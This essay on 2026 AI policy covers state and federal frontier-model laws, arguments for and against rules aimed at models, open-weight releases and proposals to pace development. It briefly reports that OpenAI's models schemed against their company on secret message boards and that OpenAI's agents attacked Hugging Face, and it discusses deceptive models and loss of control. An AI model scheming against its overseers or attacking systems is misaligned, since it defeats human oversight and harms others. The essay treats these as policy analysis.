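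Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company soon afterwards, so he is not a neutral judge of its methods. His argument is most convincing when revisions make a commitment stronger, but the freedom to revise also lets a company loosen a threshold just as its next model is about to cross it.

### From promises to legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives these promises legal force. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's June framework. Each developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that sets out their thresholds, tests and safeguards. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office,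 normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The duty to follow the framework matters most here, because a large developer that promises not to release a High model without safeguards breaks the law if it releases one anyway. However, California does not decide how demanding the framework has to be. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, reports that xAI complies by publishing a cursory document written in general terms, even though its founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence threatens humanity's existence. Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to make xAI disclose as much as its competitors do.

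Illinois's SB 315 has nearly identical disclosure duties and adds an outside audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but Bullock points out that the law gives no agency explicit power to define either. He expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The audit requirement had not yet taken effect when he wrote in July 2026, but auditors whose clients can replace them do have that incentive.

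In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a federal alternative, the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish frameworks and safety reports, and auditors would check whether their practices were "real and effective", as the sponsors put it in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The draft calls these auditors independent verification organisations. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would license them and set rules on their conflicts of interest. Bullock considered this the best federal framework proposed up to then, but he opposed the draft because it would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models.

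The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported two objections to the audits. NetChoice, a technology industry group, thought the audits could expose trade secrets. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI, which partly answers Branch's objection, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

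Bullock found another weakness in the draft. It penalises a developer that hires no auditor or withholds records, but it may not penalise one that doesn't act on the auditor's recommendations.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of the draft into a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

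- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large developers** have also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year.
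- **Very large developers** have passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. A licensed verifier assesses them continuously and reports at least every six months.

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak one can easily pass. The licensed verifier also judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed verification to writing technical standards into the statute, because verifiers can change their methods as models change.

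The bill requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk until the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A more useful model could therefore carry more risk. In the earlier example, Heron's expected damage was $500 million. If its anticipated benefits were worth $3 billion, Heron would meet a literal reading of this standard without any further safeguards.

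The bill requires verifiers to hold licences, whereas Altman suggested in 2023 that developers should hold them. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer had ignored it. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict that Illinois's auditors lack. But the bill also makes verifiers almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be strict.

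Large developers must also register, and may not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a statement of who owns them and paying a fee. The provision gives the official no ground for refusing a complete statement, so this is the kind of registration that Altman's written testimony offered as an alternative to licensing.

| | SB 53, California | SB 315, Illinois | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
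|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers of the largest models | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers |
| What they publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as in California | A safety framework and a report before each release | The same, with audit reports from the upper two tiers |
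| Who audits | Nobody | An auditor that the developer hires | Auditors that CAISI licenses | An independent auditor for large developers, and also a licensed verifier for very large ones |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody clearly | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |

The main addition to the draft is an emergency power to block models, which is different from a licensing requirement. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

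Suppose Calder has grown into the top tier, and its verifier reports the filter's failure on 20 August. Calder has fourteen days, until 3 September, to describe its response, and the verifier then has another week to judge it. Heron goes on sale on 1 September, before either deadline. The bill requires Calder to answer the recommendations but does not itself require it to adopt them, although later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

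If the verifier decides that Heron poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, which leaves time to stop the launch. But a catastrophic risk has to involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An attack that shut down intensive care across a region might qualify, but the theft of one hospital's patient records would not.

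The Under Secretary could raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them. This is a problem if, as Anthropic expects, developers need less and less computation to reach a dangerous level of ability. If a later model matched Heron's abilities using 10^25 operations, none of the bill's duties would apply to it until Congress amended the law.

The FRONTIER Act would preempt less state law than the draft. It would bar states from imposing their own rules on third-party audits, incident reports or disclosure about catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office names SB 53 and SB 315 among the laws it would preempt. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in a House committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

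### Does disclosure change anything without a power to block?

Calder could comply fully with SB 53, publish an alarming result and release Heron the same day. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, raised this kind of objection to the assessments and tests in Amodei's November essay. He points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release, so requiring tests adds little unless a bad result has consequences. He also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

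His example is Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own safety policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that the company will produce one document for the law and another "for real". A more innocent explanation is that a lawyer will advise any company to promise less in a document the state can enforce. But that is also a problem for the law, because making promises binding encourages companies to make weaker ones.

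Defenders of disclosure can answer that other people can act on a published result. A hospital can refuse to buy Heron. If someone then uses Heron to attack that hospital, Calder will struggle to argue in court that it could not have foreseen the danger. Mowshowitz himself values the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, which he says often reveal things that are embarrassing for the companies or very alarming.

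A developer's published framework can also give a court grounds to block a sale. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general could seek an injunction requiring a large developer to comply with its duties, which include following its own framework. If Calder were a large developer and had promised not to sell a High model without working safeguards, a judge could arguably stop the sale on 1 September. Calder could try to avoid this by weakening the promise first, but it would then have to publish a justification within 30 days, and the framework would still have to meet federal minimum requirements.

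Bullock replies that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security, federal officials will have to make complicated decisions, and they cannot acquire the necessary expertise in a few days or months. Running a disclosure and audit programme would let them start learning now. He cites the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 as an example of what happens without that preparation. The government seemed to be taken by surprise, and it used export controls, which were not designed for AI models, without giving the company due process. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

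It is harder to show that disclosure laws have produced the evidence their supporters promised. California's SB 53 had been in force for about three months when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the announcement changed the policy debate more than any earlier report. But Anthropic was already publishing such information voluntarily, so the law may have had little to do with the announcement. Better evidence would be a damaging result that a company published only because the law required it.

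The objection is strongest once the evidence is available. Amodei's shift from supporting disclosure to supporting a power to block is consistent with the original argument, in which disclosure was preparation for stricter rules. It also means the best-known advocate of starting with transparency no longer considers it sufficient for frontier models.

### Assessment before training and internal use

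The laws and bills described so far focus on release, but a developer's most capable model is often available only to its own staff. Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercial models. His first principle for legislation extends these assessments to the start of training and of internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

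The extension to internal use has a precedent in SB 53, which requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act includes a similar requirement. But a quarterly summary can arrive after employees have used a model for weeks. Amodei wants an assessment before they begin, and an assessment before training goes further than either.

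Under this principle, Calder would write one assessment in January, before training Heron, and another around the end of June, before its engineers start using Heron. The January estimate would be rough, but it can still be enough for an if-then commitment. If Calder estimates that Heron will probably reach the High level, it can secure its data centre before training begins, when there is no model to steal yet. The hospital test would not reveal the same ability until July, and by then a thief might already have a copy.

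Less of this information would reach the public. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to the plan, companies would disclose serious incidents publicly but could share the most sensitive material only with regulators or independent evaluators. This confidentiality is reasonable, since a full account of an unfinished model's weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to steal or misuse it. But customers and journalists cannot react to a report they never see, so more depends on the regulators and evaluators who read it. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of these assessments and asks who would carry them out and who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. He considers embedded evaluators a partial answer.

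InfoCom reports that Anthropic has begun to assess risks during training and internal use of its models. As with the 2025 transparency standard, Amodei is asking for a law that would require other companies to do what Anthropic says it already does.

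## The case against rules aimed at models

Licensing and disclosure are both based on the idea that a company has special duties when it builds or releases a very capable model. Meta, Nvidia, many start-up investors and many open-weight developers reject that idea, at least in part, and think the law should deal with what people do with AI. Others are sceptical too. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's latest proposals to Congress met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

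### What Nvidia, Meta and the investors want

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave his most recent statement to a closed-door congressional hearing on 1 December 2026. He defended open models, saying that researchers can examine and improve them and start-ups can build on them. He said Americans should be able to use both open and closed models "with rigorous evaluation and ..." (full text in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). He had reason to sound cooperative, because the committees also wanted to know whether a customer had diverted Nvidia's chips to China, and he was "freshly reinstated" in his job, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings*.

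Huang was blunter on 15 September, when he told a conference in San Francisco: "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations." Amodei had argued for slowing down earlier in the same keynote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. That month Huang also put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. But in August he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The two positions are compatible if he thinks each laboratory should judge its own safety. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he does not want speed to mean releasing unsafe products.

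Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also wants to leave the decision to each company. In a September post on X, he rejected a coordinated slowdown and said laboratories already had the responsibility and the incentive to slow down when safety required it, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). He was more open to government action in a long essay in August, where he said that public policy would be necessary for a good outcome but that restricting open-source AI "would be a mistake", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

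Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI start-ups, has long argued that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. The American Innovators Network, a start-up lobbying group that the firm backs, makes the same distinction in *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, a fact sheet defending a temporary federal halt to new state AI laws. The group also worries that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms.

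### Harm comes from uses, which the law already covers

Anyone who uses Heron to break into a hospital's network commits a crime under American law, just as if they had written the attack themselves. A bank that uses Heron to turn down borrowers because of their race breaks fair lending law. Neither law has to mention AI, because legislators have already banned the acts themselves, and courts have long experience of judging them.

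A rule aimed at the model affects good and bad uses alike. If an authority holds Heron back to stop a criminal from breaking into the hospital's network, the hospital's own staff can't use it to find and fix the weakness either. The American Innovators Network therefore wants states to keep enforcing rules about how platforms behave, such as age checks and parental consent, and to lose only the power to control how developers design and train models.

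Zuckerberg thinks commercial pressure will reduce much of the remaining risk. He argues that people will not want agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) that depart from their instructions, and that companies are liable if their systems cause harm. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as relying on market forces and competition.

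This gives Calder a good reason to make Heron obey its customers. But a criminal would also be happy with an agent that follows instructions, and the hospital he attacks may not be a customer. Calder profits from pleasing the attacker, like any other customer, unless its reputation suffers. The hospital would have to rely on liability for protection, and liability works poorly when the damage is greater than the company can pay.

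The use-based approach has more trouble with harm that no user intended. Platformer, in a reply to Zuckerberg's essay, cites revelations that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. No customer was misusing those models. If a model like that damaged another company's network, prosecutors might find nobody who intended the damage, and the victim would have to sue the developer for negligence. A judge would then have to decide how the developer should have trained and tested its model, a question the use-based approach was supposed to keep the law out of.

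The case against rules aimed at models is strong for fraud, discrimination and most everyday harm, where there is a person to blame and a court can order compensation. It is much weaker for a model that acts without instructions and for attacks so destructive that punishing someone afterwards achieves little.

### A developer cannot foresee or control every use

In July, Calder tested Heron on a copy of a hospital's network. It did not test Heron on a port's cranes or a city's water pumps, and no team could test everything that millions of customers might ask for. Other companies will also connect Heron to their own software and train it further on their data, and the resulting products may do things that Heron could not do when Calder tested it.

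In 2024, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI start-ups, compared a model to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer cannot make it safe for all of them. In his view, safety is a property of the finished application, so the law should place duties on whoever builds it.

He was arguing against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The bill would also have kept a developer responsible for altered copies of its model unless someone else had spent at least $10 million on the further training. If Calder had published Heron's weights and a stranger had spent $5,000 training away its safeguards against attacking hospitals, Calder would still have had duties concerning the altered copy, which it had never seen and could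 not switch off. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Supporters of model rules can reply that a developer does not have to foresee everything. Amodei's proposal in June listed four dangers, and testers can look for each of them. Calder found that Heron could break into the hospital network, so Calder cannot plausibly call such an attack unforeseeable, even if it does not know who would carry it out. American product law already makes manufacturers guard against some kinds of misuse that they can reasonably expect, so the duty would not be entirely new.

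The developer is also sometimes the only party that can easily reduce the danger. Calder can leave detailed material on dangerous viruses out of Heron's training data, but a hospital software company that buys access to the finished model cannot, and may not know what the data contained. Ng's motor is a poor comparison here, because a buyer can read a motor's power and speed off a label, while even Calder needs weeks of testing to learn what Heron can do.

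The point about control depends on how Calder releases Heron. If Heron runs on Calder's own servers, Calder can watch for suspicious requests, block an account or improve the filter quickly. It permanently loses this control when it publishes the weights. But Calder knows this before it publishes, which seems a reason to test an open-weight model more carefully.

Still, testers will miss things, and other people's software may give a model abilities it lacked at release. It would be unfair to punish Calder for everything it failed to foresee. This is a reason to limit a developer's duties to a short list of dangers and to reasonable precautions, but it does not show that the developer should have no duties.

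### Open-weight models spread security and power

Open-weight developers have the most to lose from approval before release, because the published weights are their whole product. They say the public would lose too. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers to search for weaknesses without revealing them to an outside company. Independent researchers can study how the model works inside, but they can usually only send questions to a closed one. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* notes that security researchers can use open-weight models to investigate weaknesses without depending on a cloud service like Anthropic's Mythos.

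Zuckerberg's argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* is mainly about power. He objects to the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". He argues that everyone else would be worse off if a few companies or governments held superintelligence, and he does not believe in a "singular benevolent superintelligence". He wants superintelligence distributed so widely that people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check.

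Anthropic's brief withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, under pressure from the Commerce Department, supports his case. Companies that had built their business on either model had no say. If they had been running an open-weight model on their own machines, neither Anthropic nor the department could have switched that model off.

For the same reason, nobody can recall an open-weight model when it turns out to be dangerous. If the filter on a hosted Heron fails, Calder can repair it for every customer at once, but once Calder has published the weights, users can run Heron without the filter. Calder could also train Heron to refuse requests for break-ins, but users with the weights can undo that training. Tom's Hardware reports that anyone who rents enough computing power can download versions of leading Chinese models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, without their safeguards. These versions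 are on Hugging Face, which Nvidia owns.

Whether an open release improves security overall depends partly on how fast defenders can act. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same software and an open-weight Heron finds a serious flaw in it. If 950 of them fix the flaw within a month, an attacker with the same model can still target the other 50. Zuckerberg's partial solution is to give the government early access to the most powerful models, along with engineers to find and repair weaknesses. But he wants to do this without delaying public release, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, so the length of defenders' head start would depend on Meta's release schedule. A head start is also less useful in biology, where defenses can't be distributed as software updates.

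Open-weight developers can reply that a new model should be compared with what is already available. If Kimi K3.1 Pro can already break into the hospital as well as Heron can, publishing Heron adds little danger. This is a good defence of models somewhat behind the best, but not of the first model published with a dangerous new ability. Once that model is out, other developers can use it to justify releasing their own.

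An open-weight release may also give away little power. Fox Business reports that Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August, has 30 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Someone with one laptop has far less computing power than Meta, which can run vast numbers of copies of stronger models in its data centres. Users can download and alter Muse Glimmer but do not get everything that went into making it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. They would struggle to build its successor, so they may have to wait for Meta to release one. Competing interests can also check one another only while each side controls its own AI, and Platformer objects that Zuckerberg worries about someone monopolising these systems when the danger may be that people lose control of them.

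Meta does not propose to publish all its models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence and wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). He therefore accepts that some models may be too dangerous to publish, but he wants Meta to decide which ones. He also opposes restrictions on other developers' models, and has said that banning foreign open-source models would not be productive, even though some of them compete with Meta's (Mint, *Mark Zuckerberg says U.S. should accelerate AI development, not restrict it*).

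### One state's training rules bind the whole country

Calder cannot train one Heron for California and another for Texas, because a large training run is too expensive to repeat for each state. The run also draws on data and computers from all over the country. *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025) bases a constitutional argument on these facts. If California makes Calder change how it trains Heron, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they never voted for California's legislators. Calder could avoid making the change by leaving California, but Frazier presumes that a developer would rather comply than lose so many users.

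In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from sows kept in very small spaces, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Frazier argues that AI training is different because a farmer could keep one group of pigs for California and another for everyone else, but a model developer cannot do the equivalent. The distinction is sensible, but courts may not accept it. In the same case, the justices declined to treat state laws as almost automatically invalid because of their effects in other states.

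Frazier would have the federal government regulate how developers build and distribute models, and have states regulate how schools, hospitals and the police use them. For three years, his draft law would stop states from licensing developers or requiring safety tests of advanced models, though it would allow waivers in some cases.

This argument is about which government should act, and it is compatible with very strict rules. Congress could adopt Frazier's division and then require a federal licence for every frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would override some state laws and put national duties in their place. Opponents of all model rules therefore cannot rely on this argument. Frazier's draft also removes the states' powers before Congress has agreed on a replacement. If Congress remained deadlocked, nobody would regulate training for those three years.

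The argument also applies to some state laws more than others. A state that licensed training would decide whether the rest of the country got Heron. California's SB 53 mostly holds Calder to promises that Calder itself writes and publishes. It is hard to see how this harms people in Texas, who can read the promises too, though fifty different state reporting forms would be a nuisance for Calder.

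Some supporters of a federal halt on state AI laws described it as narrower than it was. The American Innovators Network wrote that the halt would restrict only laws that tried to control the architecture, design or training of models. The text the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 also covered state laws on "automated decision systems", such as software that screens job applicants or tenants. Those laws regulate use, and the group says states should keep rules of that kind. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the halt from the bill.

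### The tests and limits they accept

Meta opposes a slowdown but accepts outside checking. In his September post, Zuckerberg called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted a larger and more varied group of them. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait. He also said Meta had committed to using most of its computing power for products that serve people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and that other laboratories could do the same. This commitment is close to one of Amodei's aims, but Meta would be free to drop it.

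Zuckerberg has also given up some formal authority over releases. Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). If that board is Meta's board of directors, its power to check him is limited, because he controls most shareholder votes and can replace the directors. Meta, which refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for model developers, seems willing to accept evaluators as long as they cannot overrule it.

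The investors want Congress to legislate, which Huang said in September was unnecessary. In a December 2025 plan for federal legislation, Andreessen Horowitz supported a national transparency standard for models alongside penalties for harmful uses. The American Innovators Network also asks for a national framework. Both would probably accept a modest federal disclosure law more readily than a licensing requirement, particularly if it replaced the state laws.

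Nvidia now accepts considerable regulation of its chips. On 30 November it said it trusted Congress to limit which chips, and how many, companies can export to countries of concern. It also supported legislation to back the Commerce Department's rules on remote access to chips. Huang still argues for selling widely within those limits, partly because he fears that other countries will otherwise build on Chinese technology. But because Nvidia accepts government limits on chip sales, it cannot easily object in principle to government limits on models.

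Huang called for "rigorous evaluation" of open models but did not tell the committees who should evaluate a model or what should happen if it failed. Tom's Hardware interprets him as wanting American open-weight models released under legislation that does not yet exist. If such a law required evaluation before release and kept models that failed off Hugging Face, Huang would be supporting the kind of rule he rejected in September.

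## The case for slowing development until safeguards catch up

Zuckerberg and Huang would let each lab decide when to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now want shared limits, because a lab that slows down alone may be overtaken by one that doesn't. OpenAI's founders suggested such a limit three years before Amodei began to campaign for one.

### From a yearly limit to pacing

On 22 May 2023, six days after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, he and two other OpenAI founders published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to "a certain rate per year", with a new organisation to back the agreement. The founders did not propose a rate or a way to measure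 capability, though they thought tracking computing power and energy use would help.

A yearly limit on capability gains doesn't depend on how well safeguards work. If the limit were 20 per cent on some agreed scale, Calder could build a model 20 per cent more capable every year even if its filters kept failing, and could go no further even if its safeguards were excellent. The 2026 proposals mostly make progress depend on safeguards instead.

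In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the company wanted governments more involved in overseeing AI development, and wanted to be able to ease off the accelerator and to brake, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). He was asking for the option to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown.

Slowing development also differs from being able to shut a system down. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would require developers to keep a way to suspend or shut down their advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Calder could obey that law, shut Heron down after an accident and keep training Heron's successor.

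The name "pacing" seems to have come from employees of AI companies, who published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Amodei linked to it when he used the phrase two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The second step includes limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", which is close to what OpenAI's founders had in mind in 2023. He warned that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. He was probably thinking of antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

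WLRN reports that Altman, Hassabis and Musk all agreed with him, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did too. President Trump did not agree, and called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

### Why slow down now and not in 2023

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause or slow AI development made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could not use them to study how such behaviour arises. He compares trying to do so to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

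Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can provoke a failure, look for its cause and test a remedy. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to work on alignment (getting a model to pursue what people intend). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other ways he would use the time, including more careful operations, longer testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

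He also thinks time is running out. He writes that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because models now help build their successors. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

His argument therefore depends on a period in which models are capable enough to study but not yet capable enough to do irreparable harm. Slowing down makes that period longer, but it helps only if safety work continues at close to its previous speed. Suppose a dangerous model is 12 months away and adequate monitoring is 24 months away. If developers halve the speed of capability work, both will arrive in 24 months. But safety researchers also use new models in their work, and if the slowdown reduced their speed by a quarter, the monitoring would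 take 32 months and arrive eight months after the dangerous model.

Amodei goes too far in dismissing a slowdown in 2023. The comparison with bacteria applies to alignment research, but governments and companies could have used the time to train auditors, protect data centres from theft and set up a public testing body, none of which required a model that could deceive anyone. Amodei now wants more time for public deliberation, which would have been just as useful three years ago. The drawbacks of a slowdown in 2023 might still have outweighed its benefits, but he would need a different argument to show that.

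### The waiting period

Companies already use AI to build AI, and some of that work is mundane. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Amodei cites making calculations on chips more efficient and writing code to filter data. He wants the law to draw a line somewhere between such work and the other extreme, full recursive self-improvement.

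His rule would bar anyone from using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable until a waiting period had passed, "perhaps" 60 to 90 days at first. If Calder finished training Heron on 30 June, its engineers could not use Heron to design its successor, write the training code or choose the data until 29 August under the shorter wait, or 28 September under the longer one. A rival that rented Heron would presumably have to wait too, since the wording covers any future frontier model, not only Calder's.

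Diario TI reports that safety work is exempt. Calder could therefore use Heron in July to look for holes in Heron's own filter, and its safety researchers would have sole use of the company's best model for two or three months. Calder could also keep using an older model whose wait was over to develop the successor. The wait would not by itself stop Calder from selling Heron on 1 September.

The exemption for safety work needs a limit, which is hard to set because much of the work at an AI company improves both safety and capability. If Heron finds errors in the training data that teach models to lie about finished work, correcting them makes the successor both more honest and more useful. A broad exemption would let most of Calder's research continue as safety work, but a narrow one would delay the safety work that the wait is supposed to protect.

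How much the wait would slow a company depends on how much AI speeds up its work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Diario TI notes that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public for commercial reasons. Suppose, based on METR's finding, that Calder needs 180 days to build a new model if Heron helps from the first day, and works at half speed without Heron. Each day Calder waits to use Heron then delays the new model by half a day. With a 60-day wait, the new model takes 210 days, or 17 per cent longer, and with a 90-day wait it takes 225 days, or 25 per cent longer. The true delay would probably be smaller, because Calder could still use its older model during the wait.

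The wait would matter much more if models could build their successors without people. Suppose Heron could build a better model in ten days by itself, and each new model could do the same. Without a rule, Calder would have nine new generations after 90 days. With a 90-day wait, each generation would take 100 days. The best argument for a fixed wait is that it slows development only a little while new models take months to build, but severely in the runaway case that Amodei fears.

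Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants the companies to stop altogether, is unimpressed by the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself. He calculates that if control is lost after six more generations, the waits will have delayed that loss by 84 days. The same calculation for the wait that Amodei wants in law gives 360 to 540 days, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Both calculations assume that capabilities don't advance during each wait. Häggström also suspects that control would be lost in fewer than six generations.

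A qualified agency could extend the wait "substantially". This may be the most important part of the rule, because extending the wait to two years would stop most AI-assisted development, but if the agency never extended it, the wait would stay at 60 to 90 days however badly a model behaved. Legislators would have to say what finding justifies an extension.

They would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities". If a 5 per cent gain did not count as significant, Calder could make fifteen such gains in a row without waiting and end with a model about twice as capable (1.05^15 is about 2.1). Comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait would prevent this. The law would also need to set a date on which training ends, because developers keep adjusting a model long after the main run. Someone would have to check what Calder's engineers ask Heron to do, and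 Amodei wants embedded evaluators to do this.

### Thresholds instead of limits on computing power

Amodei's fifth principle, which he calls pacing the frontier, depends on how good a developer's safeguards are, unlike the waiting period, which applies regardless. According to Diario TI, regulators would block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without equivalent improvements in safety. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds.

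This resembles an if-then commitment, except that a public agency would write the rule and Calder could not loosen it. Suppose the agency sets one of its thresholds at one successful break-in out of five, which is Heron's level, and requires models that reach it to have a filter that stops 95 per cent of disguised requests. Calder's filter stops 30 per cent, so Calder cannot sell Heron or train anything stronger until the filter meets the requirement. That could take two weeks if its engineers know how to repair the filter, but the delay has no set end if nobody yet knows how to build one that good.

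Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. A cap is easier to apply before training begins, but it becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a developer that stayed under a cap of 10^26 operations could build, after three years, what had once needed 8 × 10^26. Models that help with research make this worse, because they can find more efficient methods. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee, speaking personally, gave the same reason for thinking compute is a poor basis for pacing.

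A cap on computing power also gives developers no reason to improve their safeguards, because it limits careful and careless companies equally. Under Amodei's principle, a company would get its next model approved by improving its safeguards, so its commercial staff would want its safety researchers to succeed.

But nobody can measure a finished model's abilities in advance, so an order to stop training would have to rest on a forecast or on tests during the run. Defining "equivalent" is harder still, because ability and safety have no common unit, and nobody can calculate whether a 95 per cent filter is the right match for a one-in-five success rate. The agency would be making a political choice about how much risk the public should bear, even if engineers made the decision.

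The principle also goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic's representatives were showing legislators in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on about the scale that the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic. No other federal agency could suspend one. A weak filter on Heron would not necessarily meet that test, so Calder could continue under the October draft even though the November principle would stop it.

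### OpenAI's limits relative to people

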